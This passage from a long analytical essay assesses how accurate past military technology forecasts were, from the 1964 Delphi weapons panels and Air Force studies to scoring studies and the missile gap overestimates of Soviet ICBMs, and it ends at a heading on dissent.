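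Within two years of the report, American aircraft were seeding clouds to make the supply trails muddy, so by a lenient standard the forecast came true more than thirty years early. But nobody could establish how much rain the flights had added, and a treaty against hostile use of such methods opened for signature in 1977. The score of "no" uses the science panel's stricter definition.

The panel predicted "longer-endurance aircraft, perhaps nuclear-powered", and the hedge meant it could claim success for any large aircraft that stayed up longer than those of 1964. Nuclear power was an odd example, because the United States had cancelled its nuclear aircraft program in 1961, before the panel's first questionnaire.

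Gordon and Helmer were most struck by weapons that neither kill nor destroy property. In their summary, they reported a strong likelihood of such weapons, perhaps covert, that would attack "on the psychological or biological level". Eight of the 32 items loosely fit that description, including tear gas, "thought control" and germs that would destroy the will to resist. Only the simplest, tear gas and water cannon, became common, and police have used them more than armies. The panel met when counterinsurgency was in fashion in Washington, which probably explains why the list also includes perishable arms and quick transport for "police action" anywhere on Earth.

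### Dolphins, hypnosis and mind reading

The last four weapons on the list were large satellite weapons for blackmail, dolphins or porpoises that would look for submarines, mass hypnosis to recruit soldiers from an enemy's population, and mind reading. None of them appears in Gordon and Helmer's description of 2000. At least one respondent saw little point in mind reading, commenting that "most minds aren't worth reading." The panel's mistake was keeping hypnosis and mind reading on the list when a majority had rejected 26 other systems. These two shouldn't count as missed dates, because the panel placed them after everything else.

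The panel was too pessimistic about the military use of dolphins. Bauman points out that various militaries were already training marine mammals in 1964, to find mines and possibly for combat. So the panel ranked the idea 30th out of 32 when its nearest equivalent was already under way. In the early 1970s the US Navy used dolphins to guard a harbor in Vietnam against swimmers, though not to look for submarines. Secrecy probably contributed to the low ranking, because it left most members to judge only by what sounded plausible.

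### The Moon, Mars and population

The space panel forecast the first Moon landing accurately. Its median fell between 1968 and 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The panel also expected a Soviet crew to fly past the Moon in 1967 or 1968. The Soviet Union flew a spacecraft carrying tortoises around the Moon in September 1968, but it never sent a cosmonaut there. Panel members could follow the American program in the newspapers and at work, but they had to guess about the Soviet one.

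The panel's forecasts for the years after the first Moon landing were badly wrong. In Gordon and Helmer's summary, the panel expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flybys of Mars and Venus by 1984, and a crewed landing on Mars and mining on the Moon by 2000. No Apollo crew stayed on the lunar surface for much more than three days, and the last one left in 1972. The rockets that carried them could have supported a longer program. The panel had in effect assumed that Congress would keep funding the space program at the rate of the early 1960s.

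Helmer was no more cautious in *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a talk written for a Tokyo conference, in which he sorted his forecasts for 2000 by confidence. He called a permanent colony on the Moon "virtually certain" and thought people would almost certainly have reached Mars. Other forecasts in that group did well, including a population above 5 billion, slower population growth, and a credit card economy, though cash survived better than he expected.

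He then listed six developments he thought very probable: competitive fusion power, regional weather control, large-scale ocean mining, artificial life, immunization against all bacterial and viral diseases, and intelligent machines that would work with scientists. None of the six had arrived by 2000, though intelligent machines that work with scientists have arrived since.

The population panel expected 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. The forecast for 2000 was 16 percent too low, but the panel underestimated growth by about a third. It expected the world to add about 2 billion people between 1963 and 2000, and the world added about 3 billion. The panel's median forecast for 2100 was about 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022.

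Simple arithmetic would have done better. Growth was running at about 2 percent a year in the early 1960s, and if it had continued at that rate for 37 years it would have given

$$3.1 \times 1.02^{37} \approx 6.4 \text{ billion}$$

in 2000. The panel was right that growth would slow, but it expected people to take up birth control faster than they did. Gordon and Helmer had noticed that acceptance of birth control was the hardest part to predict, and they wondered whether another round or two of exchanged reasons would have left the panel so optimistic.

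### The chance of a major war

The war panel's median estimate was a 10 percent chance of another major war within ten years. For 25 years, Gordon and Helmer's report gives a median of 25 percent in the summary but 20 percent in the later discussion. Its description of 1984, twenty years ahead, gives an 80 to 85 percent chance that no third world war will have happened, or a 15 to 20 percent chance of one.

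These numbers fit together better than they seem to. Suppose the risk is the same every year. A 10 percent chance in ten years is a 90 percent chance of peace, so the chance of war in 25 years is

$$1 - 0.9^{2.5} \approx 0.23$$

and in twenty years it is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The two published figures for 25 years lie on either side of what a constant risk implies. The panel probably did not think the danger was either growing or fading much.

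No such war came by 1974 or by 1989. That tells us very little about whether the panel's 10 percent estimate was right, since it already implied a 90 percent chance of peace over ten years. An estimate of 1 percent would have implied a 99 percent chance, so the outcome favors that lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). The outcome counts more strongly against an estimate of 50 percent, favoring the panel's by a factor of 1.8 (0.90/0.50).

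Testing the panel's figure against outcomes alone would take centuries. If the risk were 10 percent a decade and each decade were independent, the probability of unbroken peace would take 29 decades to fall below 5 percent. In practice the risk also changes with weapons, leaders and crises. Studying how close particular crises came to war gives better evidence, though it also relies on judgment.

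The panel's answers on how a war might start are more useful to a planner. Members estimated that a war would have a 45 percent chance of starting through escalation of a political crisis, 37 percent through escalation of a smaller war already under way, 11 percent by accident, and only 7 percent through a surprise attack outside an open crisis. American planners had worried most about surprise attack over the previous decade.

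The members also proposed 42 ways to make war less likely. They rated only a few high for desirability, effectiveness and likelihood. One of these was for both sides to develop weapons that could survive an attack and strike back later but could not be used for a surprise attack. This forecast was half right. Both countries built missile submarines that were very hard to find, but they also built accurate land-based missiles with MIRVs, which could attack the other side's silos.

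Members estimated how far the risk would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures the members favored. The group's median ten-year estimate fell by 75 percent, but the typical member cut his own estimate by only 25 percent. With about a dozen answers, a few people near the middle can move the median a long way.

### What the weapons panel left out

A score based only on the listed weapons ignores those that the panel never dated. The first questionnaire had asked for ideas about military intelligence and passive defense as well as weapons, so the scope was wide. Still, the 32 items that the panel dated do not include several of the most important developments of the next two decades:

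- **MIRV:** The United States put its first missile with independently targeted warheads into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years.
- **Satellite navigation:** The US Navy began using navigation satellites in 1964, and the Pentagon launched the first GPS satellite in 1978. The 48 items of the space panel don't mention navigation either.
- **Precision-guided bombs:** In 1972 American aircraft used them to cripple the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of earlier attack flights.
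- **Stealth aircraft:** The Air Force had its first squadron in service in 1983 and kept the aircraft secret until 1988.
- **Pilotless reconnaissance aircraft:** American drones were photographing China by the end of 1964.

Either nobody proposed these technologies or a majority voted them out, and for a planner the result is the same. All of them except stealth aircraft entered service within about six years of the forecast, the period in which the panel's dates were otherwise most reliable. Secrecy explains only part of this, since officials had classified the early work on multiple warheads and the drone flights, but engineers discussed satellite navigation openly.

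The panel named many of the parts of later weapons. It listed lasers as illuminators, but not bombs that follow the reflected light. It listed submarines made of materials that are hard to detect, but did not apply the same idea to aircraft. Its members tended to think of dramatic new weapons, such as beams, germs and artificial storms, while much of the real change came from finding targets and hitting them more accurately. Work and Brimley's *20YY*, which looked ahead to warfare with robots, covered the rise of guided munitions as history in its own chapter.

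Helmer saw part of the problem in 1967, when he wrote that future studies should stop asking about each development in isolation, because one development can make another easier to build or more attractive to buy. The 1964 questionnaires had asked for a separate date for each item, so no panelist had to consider what a laser, a small sensor and a bomb might do together.

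## Which defense forecasts proved accurate and which kinds failed

Seven of the 16 weapons that the 1964 panels listed arrived on time, but nobody has shown that the panels' dates led to a purchase. Other forecasters worked for the officers who controlled the money. The Air Force ran five large technology studies between 1945 and 1986, and two of them, *Toward New Horizons* (1945) and *Project Forecast* (1964), shaped what it built.

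### Air Force forecasts that became programs

*Toward New Horizons* was von Kármán's answer to Arnold's request for advice on the air power of the coming decades. In 1945 his group toured German laboratories, questioned their scientists and sent home documents and equipment. On August 22 he gave Arnold a preliminary volume with eight "fundamental realities" of future air war. Michael Gorn's official Air Force history, *Harnessing the Genie* (1988), lists them.

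Several of the eight came true. Von Kármán expected aircraft to fly much faster than sound, and the Air Force had a supersonic fighter in service nine years later. He expected unmanned weapons to reach targets several thousand miles away, which Atlas could do by 1959. He also forecast that a small amount of explosive would destroy several square miles, but the United States had already done this at Hiroshima 16 days earlier. He was wrong that only extremely fast aircraft and missiles would get past homing missiles. From about 1960 bomber crews planned to fly in low, under radar coverage, and the first stealth aircraft was slower than sound.

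His worst forecast was about atomic propulsion. He calculated that nuclear fuel held about 1.5 million times the energy of gasoline and thought it might give aircraft unlimited range. That figure did not account for the weight of the shielding a crew would need, and the United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear aircraft program before cancelling it.

Von Kármán also proposed that the Air Forces spend 5 percent of a wartime year's budget on research, because American companies invested about 5 percent of their yearly profits in it. A peacetime budget would be only 15 to 20 percent of a wartime one, so research would take between a quarter and a third of it. The Air Force didn't adopt that share, but it did set up the permanent advisory board and the separate research command he wanted.

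Accurate forecasts did not always influence planning. More than 300 people worked on a sequel at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in 1957 and 1958, again under von Kármán. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik between the two summer sessions, and Air Force leaders wanted to know how to catch up. They received 13 volumes of balanced advice and ignored them. Gorn reports that they considered the study irrelevant rather than wrong.

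General Bernard Schriever, who had run the Air Force's missile program, directed *Project Forecast*, a study by nearly 500 people from the services, universities, companies and other agencies. His staff screened each technical idea for cost and military need before anyone turned it into a proposed weapon. The study recommended very large transport aircraft, light composite materials, aircraft that could take off vertically, and low-yield nuclear weapons. The Air Force ordered the C-5, then its largest transport, in 1965, and composite parts were flying on fighters by the early 1970s. But the Air Force didn't have a vertical-takeoff transport in regular service until the 2000s.

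Gorn says that the Air Force eventually carried out much of *Project Forecast*. But Schriever headed the command that developed and bought the Air Force's weapons, so his forecast was partly a plan. Its success is weaker evidence of foresight because he could fund what he predicted.

### The ICBM and the first Soviet bomb

Experts disagreed about the ICBM in 1945. German engineers had already done calculations for a missile that could cross an ocean, and von Kármán thought such a missile practical. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December that it would be impossible for many years and that the public should leave it out of its thinking. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, cites Bush's forecast as a familiar example of expert error.

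Bush was only partly wrong. He was describing a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city precisely, and nobody in 1945 knew how to build one. The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM twelve years later, which arguably fits his forecast of "many years". His advice to wait did more damage than his timeline alone would have, because a country that waits until a weapon looks feasible gets it years late. The Air Force cancelled its first ICBM project in 1947, mainly to save money, and didn't start another until 1951.

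Von Neumann's panel changed the problem in February 1954. The first American thermonuclear device, tested in 1952, weighed more than 50 tons, but the panel expected weapon designers to make warheads light enough for a missile. A much more powerful warhead also doesn't have to land as close to its target. The distance at which a bomb wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so a one-megaton warhead, with 50 times the energy of a 20-kiloton bomb, wrecks buildings

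$$50^{1/3} \approx 3.7$$

times as far away. If the smaller bomb destroys most buildings within about a mile, the larger one does so within almost four. The Air Force had required Atlas to land within 1,500 feet of its target, and the panel advised relaxing that to two or three miles.

With a lighter warhead and a looser accuracy requirement, engineers could design a smaller rocket with simpler guidance. The panel thought the United States could have its first ICBMs by about 1960, given enough money and better management, and the Air Force declared Atlas ready in September 1959. The forecast covered a short period, and within weeks thermonuclear tests in the Pacific confirmed its assumption about warheads. The panel also considered the warhead, rocket and guidance together, whereas the 1964 panels dated each item separately. Bush had been right about the guidance available in 1945, but he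 assumed missiles would need a precision that thermonuclear warheads later made unnecessary.

American analysts misdated the first Soviet atomic bomb, although nobody doubted that such a bomb was feasible. On September 20, 1949, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Soviet scientists had already tested one on August 29. On September 3, an American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the test, but the analysts who wrote the memorandum evidently didn't know what it meant.

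Analysts had overestimated how long a uranium shortage would delay the Soviet bomb, and they didn't know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project. Bush did better on this question than on missiles. In 1944 he and the chemist James Conant told the Secretary of War that another technically advanced country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might take as long as 20 years. Bush and Conant reasoned from what any capable country could do, while Groves relied on a belief about Soviet industry and ore that he couldn't check.

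### Scores from 14 to 76 percent

People remember spectacular hits and misses, so famous cases can't show how often forecasters are right. Researchers have scored a few larger sets of forecasts. In 2020, the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* still found little work on how well people forecast more than five years ahead.

Three studies scored forecasts over much longer horizons. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Richard Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of the 100 forecasts for 2000 in Kahn and Wiener's book. Those ratings produced the figure of about 45 percent that Open Philanthropy later published. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts from many sources. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored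 military forecasts from the 1990s for 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | Eight judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event came close to the forecast year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 | A finished system existed somewhere in the world | 76% on average |

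Albright's judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of worldwide communications, business computers and direct satellite broadcasts. They gave some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective missile defense, which the 1964 weapons panel had also got wrong.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks this was their sincere estimate. They gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" items even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is a probability of at most 83 percent, so they must have thought the main list was likelier than that. If so, they were badly overconfident.

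Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think tank report, an Army project, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists each scored the statements in their own field, from 0 for not true at all to 1 for entirely true. The average was 0.76, and 81 percent of the statements scored at least 0.5. A looser measure counted a forecast as successful if it pointed to a line of research that had advanced and still attracted money, and 89 percent met it.

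Kott and Perconti compared their result favorably with the 14 percent that Fye's group found, but the two studies' horizons barely overlap. Fye's group left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, and nearly all of Kott and Perconti's were longer than that. Forecasts are unlikely to get much better after year 20, so the difference probably comes from how the two teams scored them.

### One forecast under two rules

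Two of the sources, from 1996 and 2000, forecast that drones would carry weapons by 2020. The United States first used armed drones in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001. Kott and Perconti rate a forecast entirely true if, by 2020, a system has passed its final tests, is on sale, or is in use even experimentally, and armed drones easily meet that standard.

Fye's group required the event to fall within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. If $h$ is the horizon in years, the condition is

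$$|\text{actual year} - \text{forecast year}| \le 0.3\,h$$

For the 1996 forecast, $h$ is 24 and the allowance is 7.2 years, so the event had to happen between about 2013 and 2027. The forecast fails because armed drones came almost 12 years before that period began.

Fye's rule is harsh on a forecaster who meant "by 2020 at the latest", but a planner who took 2020 as the date would have been nearly two decades late with defenses against armed drones. Kott and Perconti's rule suits a laboratory director deciding whether to fund a line of research, while Fye's suits someone designing a bomber. Fye's group found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as later, so a planner can't correct forecast dates simply by adding a few years.

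Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for longer ones. A narrow margin of error doesn't fully explain the lower rate, because the margin grew with the forecast's length. A 5-year forecast could be off by 1.5 years and a 15-year forecast by 4.5.

Kott and Perconti's rule is also more generous than scoring by service date, the method used for the 1964 weapons. Under their rule, the rocket pistol would count because a firm sold it, and weather manipulation would count because American aircraft tried it in war. The 1964 score would rise from 7 of 16 to at least 9.

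### Scope, wording and the people who judged

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if any country had the technology. One forecast they assessed was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions. Soviet tanks could already do so in the 1980s, before anyone made the forecast, but the US Army had still not fielded such a round in 2020. An American planner studying threats would call the forecast correct but useless, while one planning American purchases would call it wrong.

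They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "It is possible, if research on Z succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available". That can make a forecast look worse than it was, since the condition may not have been met. It also discards the forecaster's estimate of the odds, so nobody can tell whether forecasters who sounded more confident were right more often.

Vague wording was a problem for every team. Kott and Perconti discarded statements such as "growing role of information" but had to guess what others meant. One was that a "combat air platform" would use a tilt-rotor, an engine that swivels so an aircraft can take off like a helicopter. The Marine Corps flew the tilt-rotor Osprey in Iraq in 2007, but one assessor scored the forecast 0 and most scored it 0.5, presumably because the Osprey is a transport.

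Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, had the same difficulty in a larger follow-up for the Pentagon in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts, set aside 187 as unfit to assess, and found the evidence to check 1,055, so the accuracy of more than half is unknown. Forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate, and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones, but no combination of the recorded features could predict which forecasts would succeed.

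All ten of Kott and Perconti's assessors worked for the Army, which had paid for some of the technology they were judging. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging the scores, giving extra weight to the assessors they considered most expert. The 89 percent figure is the most exposed to bias, because the Army helps decide which research still gets funded.

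Army scientists don't always grade forecasts leniently, however. For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked the Army's senior scientists to grade STAR21, a 1992 forecast that the National Research Council wrote for the Army, and the scientists gave it a C.

### Why information technologies score better

The only pattern common to all three scoring studies is that forecasts about computing did best. Albright's judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but no more than 50 percent in any other field, including defense. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for 38 statements about sensing, command, and cyber or electronic warfare, and 0.65 for 43 about weapons, protection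 and vehicles.

Kott and Perconti tested whether a gap that large could be luck. If a score of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of 38 information forecasts and 30 of 43 physical ones came true, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than 0.5 percent of the time. If 0.5 counts as a failure, the figures are 32 and 27, and the probability rises to 3.5 percent. Even 3.5 percent is too low, because the test treats the forecasts as independent. Many of the information forecasts are versions of one idea, that a network will show commanders a live picture of the battlefield, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

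Two pairs of contradictory forecasts also lower the physical score. One source forecast that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, which fires a projectile with electric current instead of explosive, while another forecast that no ground vehicle or aircraft would have one. The second pair conflicts in the same way over lasers. At most two of these four forecasts could be right, and they are among only nine in the category for weapons fired at visible targets, which had the lowest average, 0.50.

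The gap probably survives these objections, since Albright and Fye's group found it with other forecasts and other rules. Albright attributes it to the steady trends that computer price and performance were already following in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Physical weapons more often meet a limit that money doesn't quickly remove. The electromagnetic gun needs a power supply small enough for a vehicle, and in 2008 Lyons and colleagues judged it still about 20 years away. The US Navy stopped work on its own version in 2021.

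Kott has tried to find comparable trends for weapons. He combined bows, muskets, artillery and tanks from 1300 to 2015 in one measure, the energy a system can direct at a target per unit of time and weight. Since the 1830s it has doubled about every 15 years, which implies growth over 20 years of

$$2^{20/15} \approx 2.5$$

times. Kott admits that individual weapons scatter widely around the curve. He also chose the formula after seeing the history, so the test will be how well it fits weapons that don't exist yet. Even if it holds, it won't tell an army which kind of weapon to buy.

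Physical limits help forecasters rule out some developments. In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon rejected claims that new sensors would make the oceans transparent, because no useful radiation penetrates more than 100 to 200 meters of seawater. He also rated 29 technologies by how fast they would advance by 2020, then reassessed them in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). He left 19 ratings unchanged, lowered seven and raised three, and gave himself an A-minus.

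Nearly all the accurate forecasts were of slow change. O'Hanlon correctly expected "revolutionary" progress in computer hardware and software. He also expected "high" progress in eight other fields, but he later lowered seven of those ratings, including the ones for chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons, and raised robotics to revolutionary. A rule that computers would change radically and everything else only moderately would have matched 26 of his 29 revised ratings, while his original forecasts matched 19. But the rule would have missed robotics, which changed warfare more than most of the fields the rule would have rated correctly.

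### What nobody forecast

All of these except the Army's C leave out omissions, as the 1964 score does. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and consider an omission as serious as a wrong forecast. Counting omissions requires a list of everything important that happened, and no such list exists. People would also disagree about what belongs on it and about whether the internet, the web browser and the search engine are one development or three.

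Lyons's group attempted a list anyway, by asking the Army's scientists what the 1992 study had missed. Their appendix lists 28 topics as about right, 6 as underestimated, 27 as overestimated, 23 as wrong and 22 as missed. Call the 34 topics that were right or underestimated hits ($H$), the 50 overestimated or wrong topics false alarms ($F$), and the 22 missed topics omissions ($M$). Then

$$\frac{H}{H+F} = \frac{34}{84} \approx 40\% \qquad \frac{H}{H+M} = \frac{34}{56} \approx 61\%$$

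The first figure is the share of forecasts that came true, which is what the other studies measure. The second is the share of important developments that the study foresaw, so even by this list it missed almost two in five. The figures are rough, because neural nets are listed as both overestimated and wrong, and some of the omissions are small technical complaints. The true number of omissions could also be much higher, since the scientists could only list what occurred to them.

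The 2008 review's verdict on neural nets, computer programs that learn from examples, was itself premature. Within ten years they had become the main technique in artificial intelligence. Scoring a forecast on its due date doesn't show whether the idea was bad or just late.

The most serious omissions were in computing and communications, the field where forecasts are most accurate. The 1992 study missed the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless devices, handheld satellite navigation receivers, and information security. In 2000, O'Hanlon predicted much better computers but underestimated how vulnerable they would make the weapons that depended on them. He later thought this vulnerability might be the most consequential development of the period. Forecasters can extrapolate a chip's speed much more easily than they can predict how people will use fast chips or how an enemy will attack them.

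The Air Force's study, finished in 1995, included the internet, wireless networks and handheld navigation receivers. By then the public was already using web browsers, so the Air Force panel could describe what the Army's panel would have had to imagine three years earlier.

Screening can also cause a forecast to miss important ideas. For a 1986 successor to *Project Forecast*, the Air Force gathered about 2,000 ideas, 1,100 of them from companies, universities and think tanks. Gorn reports that the staff formally reviewed all 900 of the project's own ideas but rejected 90 percent of the outside ideas without a formal review. Nobody recorded how many of the roughly 990 rejected ideas later proved important.

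A false alarm, such as an electromagnetic gun that never works, wastes the Army's money and time, but an omission may leave American forces facing a rival's weapon in battle without a defense. The 76 percent accuracy rate for long-range forecasts doesn't account for weapons the forecasts omitted, so planners can't infer from it that only about a quarter of the future is uncertain.

More data doesn't automatically prevent forecasting failures. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) notes that useful warning data existed before the Pearl Harbor and September 11, 2001, attacks, and that acting on it might have averted them. The report also points out that accuracy can't be the only test of a forecast, since nobody knows in advance which forecasts are accurate.

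Forecasters can name a technology and still miss its effect, as they did with drones. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements include palm-sized drones that scout for front-line troops and swarms of armed drones that destroy ground targets. In 2018 O'Hanlon still thought drones important only in certain niches. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird 2026) reports that by August 2026 O'Hanlon was discussing a "close fight revolution" in light of the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Much of the change in Ukraine came from armed drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, which soldiers could use by the thousand, but none of the 81 statements mentions price.

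## How the Soviet missile force was overestimated, 1957 to 1961

The missile gap began with an accurate forecast of Soviet missile technology. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, and within two years American analysts had worked out its weight and the size of its warhead. But their February 1960 estimates of how many of these missiles Soviet forces would field by mid-1961 were 35 to 50 times too high.

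### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

American intelligence agencies had already overestimated the Soviet bomber force. In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber, and Air Force intelligence guessed that the factory had built about twice as many. Its analysts estimated the factory's floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that the workers would work two shifts and get faster with practice, and that a second factory would open. They forecast about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, roughly the number that American targeting studies suggested the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States.

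CIA economists under Edward Proctor checked the bomber forecast against tail numbers in photographs of the Soviet planes. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was apparently making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA papers, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the episode. Kaplan argues that after Sputnik the agencies could drop the bomber forecast and keep the belief behind it, that Soviet leaders wanted a force big enough to destroy America's. They applied the forecast's figure of 500 to ICBMs instead.

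In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), the intelligence agencies "arbitrarily defined" 10 missiles at finished launch sites as a first capability and 500 as a substantial one. Nobody derived the 500 from evidence. The agencies then estimated when the Soviet Union could reach each number. They expected the first 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959, about two years earlier than in their previous estimate, and 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 125.

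The numbers frightened people because the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, kept its bombers at a limited number of known bases that an ICBM could reach in half an hour. In November 1957 a panel of outside experts warned President Eisenhower about this. The panel grew out of a study of civil defense shelters, and more than ninety people took part, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Its findings, usually called the Gaither Report after its chairman, appear in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). The panel thought SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" to Soviet ICBMs by 1959, and it considered the next two years critical. At the start of 1960 the Soviet Union still had no ICBMs in service.

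### What analysts could measure

American radar in Turkey tracked Soviet test flights, and other stations recorded telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers. In 1959 a panel of experts used this evidence to estimate that the missile weighed about 500,000 pounds and its warhead 6,000 pounds. Both estimates were correct, but the panel put the engines' thrust at 750,000 pounds, when it was actually a million.

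None of this showed how many missiles Soviet factories were making or where crews were installing them. Sherman Kent, who ran the Board of National Estimates, admitted this in a February 1961 draft briefing note included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent thought the agencies knew the missile's performance fairly well, but he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". The agencies would have given no numbers for a less important weapon, but they gave numbers for the ICBM because the United States had no defense against it.

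Analysts' best evidence was photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet. But the U-2 made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy over Soviet missiles, partly because of Soviet protests. Analysts reasoned that the Soviet missile was so heavy it had to travel by train, so its launch sites would be near railways, but the planes had photographed only some of the lines.

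The agencies also had Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's February 1959 announcement that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter report in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, that Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Proctor had exposed the bomber gap as false by checking an assumption about production against serial numbers, but he had none for missiles.

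For everything else, analysts relied on American experience. They asked American contractors how many tests a missile needed, how long a launch site took to build and how many workers it required. But the United States had barely begun to deploy missiles, so there was little experience to draw on.

### Too few tests

By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs and had then stopped for a while. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, thought the CIA must be missing tests. Convair's engineers believed that a missile needed at least 20 test flights before anyone could rely on it, so Lanphier reasoned that the Soviet Union must have flown many more than six if it was going to have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960.

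Lanphier took his argument to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, who brought him to see Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence. Dulles ordered a check, which found no missing tests. The investigators suspected that Lanphier's Air Force sources were counting shorter-range missiles, which the radar in Turkey could also detect.

Lanphier had an interest in a high estimate, since a large Soviet force would help Convair sell missiles. But he was right that the test count and the force estimate could not both be correct. The CIA was sure of its test count, so it had good reason in 1958 to doubt its forecast of hundreds of missiles. But it was reluctant to conclude from a pause in testing that no more tests were coming, and it had no replacement forecast.

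In August 1959 Dulles consulted the Hyland panel, a group of missile experts that included Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft and senior officers from all three services. The Soviet Union had carried out 10 tests by the panel's previous meeting, in November 1958, and the members had expected 20 to 30 more by July, but there were only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not the crash program the agencies had suspected in 1957.

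The panel still expected the Soviet Union to deploy 400 to 500 missiles, perhaps by late 1962. Its members took the slow testing to mean that the Soviet Union would reach a large force later, and did not consider that it might want a small one. Because the tests continued and they saw no sign of a successor, they were confident that Soviet forces would deploy this missile. But Dulles had asked them whether some of the tests were really for space rockets. The missile became the main rocket of the Soviet space program, so continued flights were weak evidence that the military wanted it in large numbers.

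### How the agencies reached 140 to 200

On February 9, 1960, the agencies approved their most important estimate of the period, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). They acknowledged in it that they had no direct intelligence on Soviet plans for these forces. They used two methods to arrive at a number.

The intelligence agencies first calculated how many ICBMs on launchers Soviet planners might want in order to have a very high assurance of severely damaging SAC's bases and other unprotected sites in mid-1961. The answer ranged from 225, if the missiles were as accurate and reliable as the evidence allowed, to 470, if they were as poor as the evidence allowed. Adding the American missile sites that had some protection against blast raised these figures to 480 and 1,340. The agencies thought 480 would require a crash program, and they saw no sign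 of one. They settled on a smaller Soviet goal, a force that could deter an American attack and weaken one that seemed about to begin.

Then they calculated what Soviet industry could deliver. They assumed that one large factory was already assembling missiles and would work up to 15 a month, while builders worked up to finishing nine launchers a month. Starting from an assumed 35 launchers in mid-1960, a year at nine a month gives

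$$35 + 12 \times 9 = 143$$

which is close to the estimate's lower figure of 140. A second factory, and faster construction to match, would bring the total to 200. The agencies had identified neither the factories nor any launch site outside the test range. They also made no allowance for serious delays, although they noted that delays were usual in such programs.

Parkinson and Potter compare the estimate with the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviet Union had. The last two columns show each estimate divided by that number.

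| Date | Agencies | Air Force | Actual | Agencies ÷ actual | Air Force ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 | 46 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 | 10 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 | 7 |

The ratios of estimated to actual launchers fall after 1961 because the Soviet Union began to deploy newer missiles, but the gap in the number of launchers kept growing. The agencies overestimated the force by 136 to 196 launchers for mid-1961 and by 259 to 359 for mid-1963.

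Even the forecast for less than five months ahead was nine times too high. The agencies later estimated that a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build, so nearly every launcher forecast for mid-1961 would have had to be under construction by the end of 1959. The agencies were therefore wrong about the present, since their forecast implied that work had already begun on more than a hundred launchers that nobody had seen.

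### Who dissented and why

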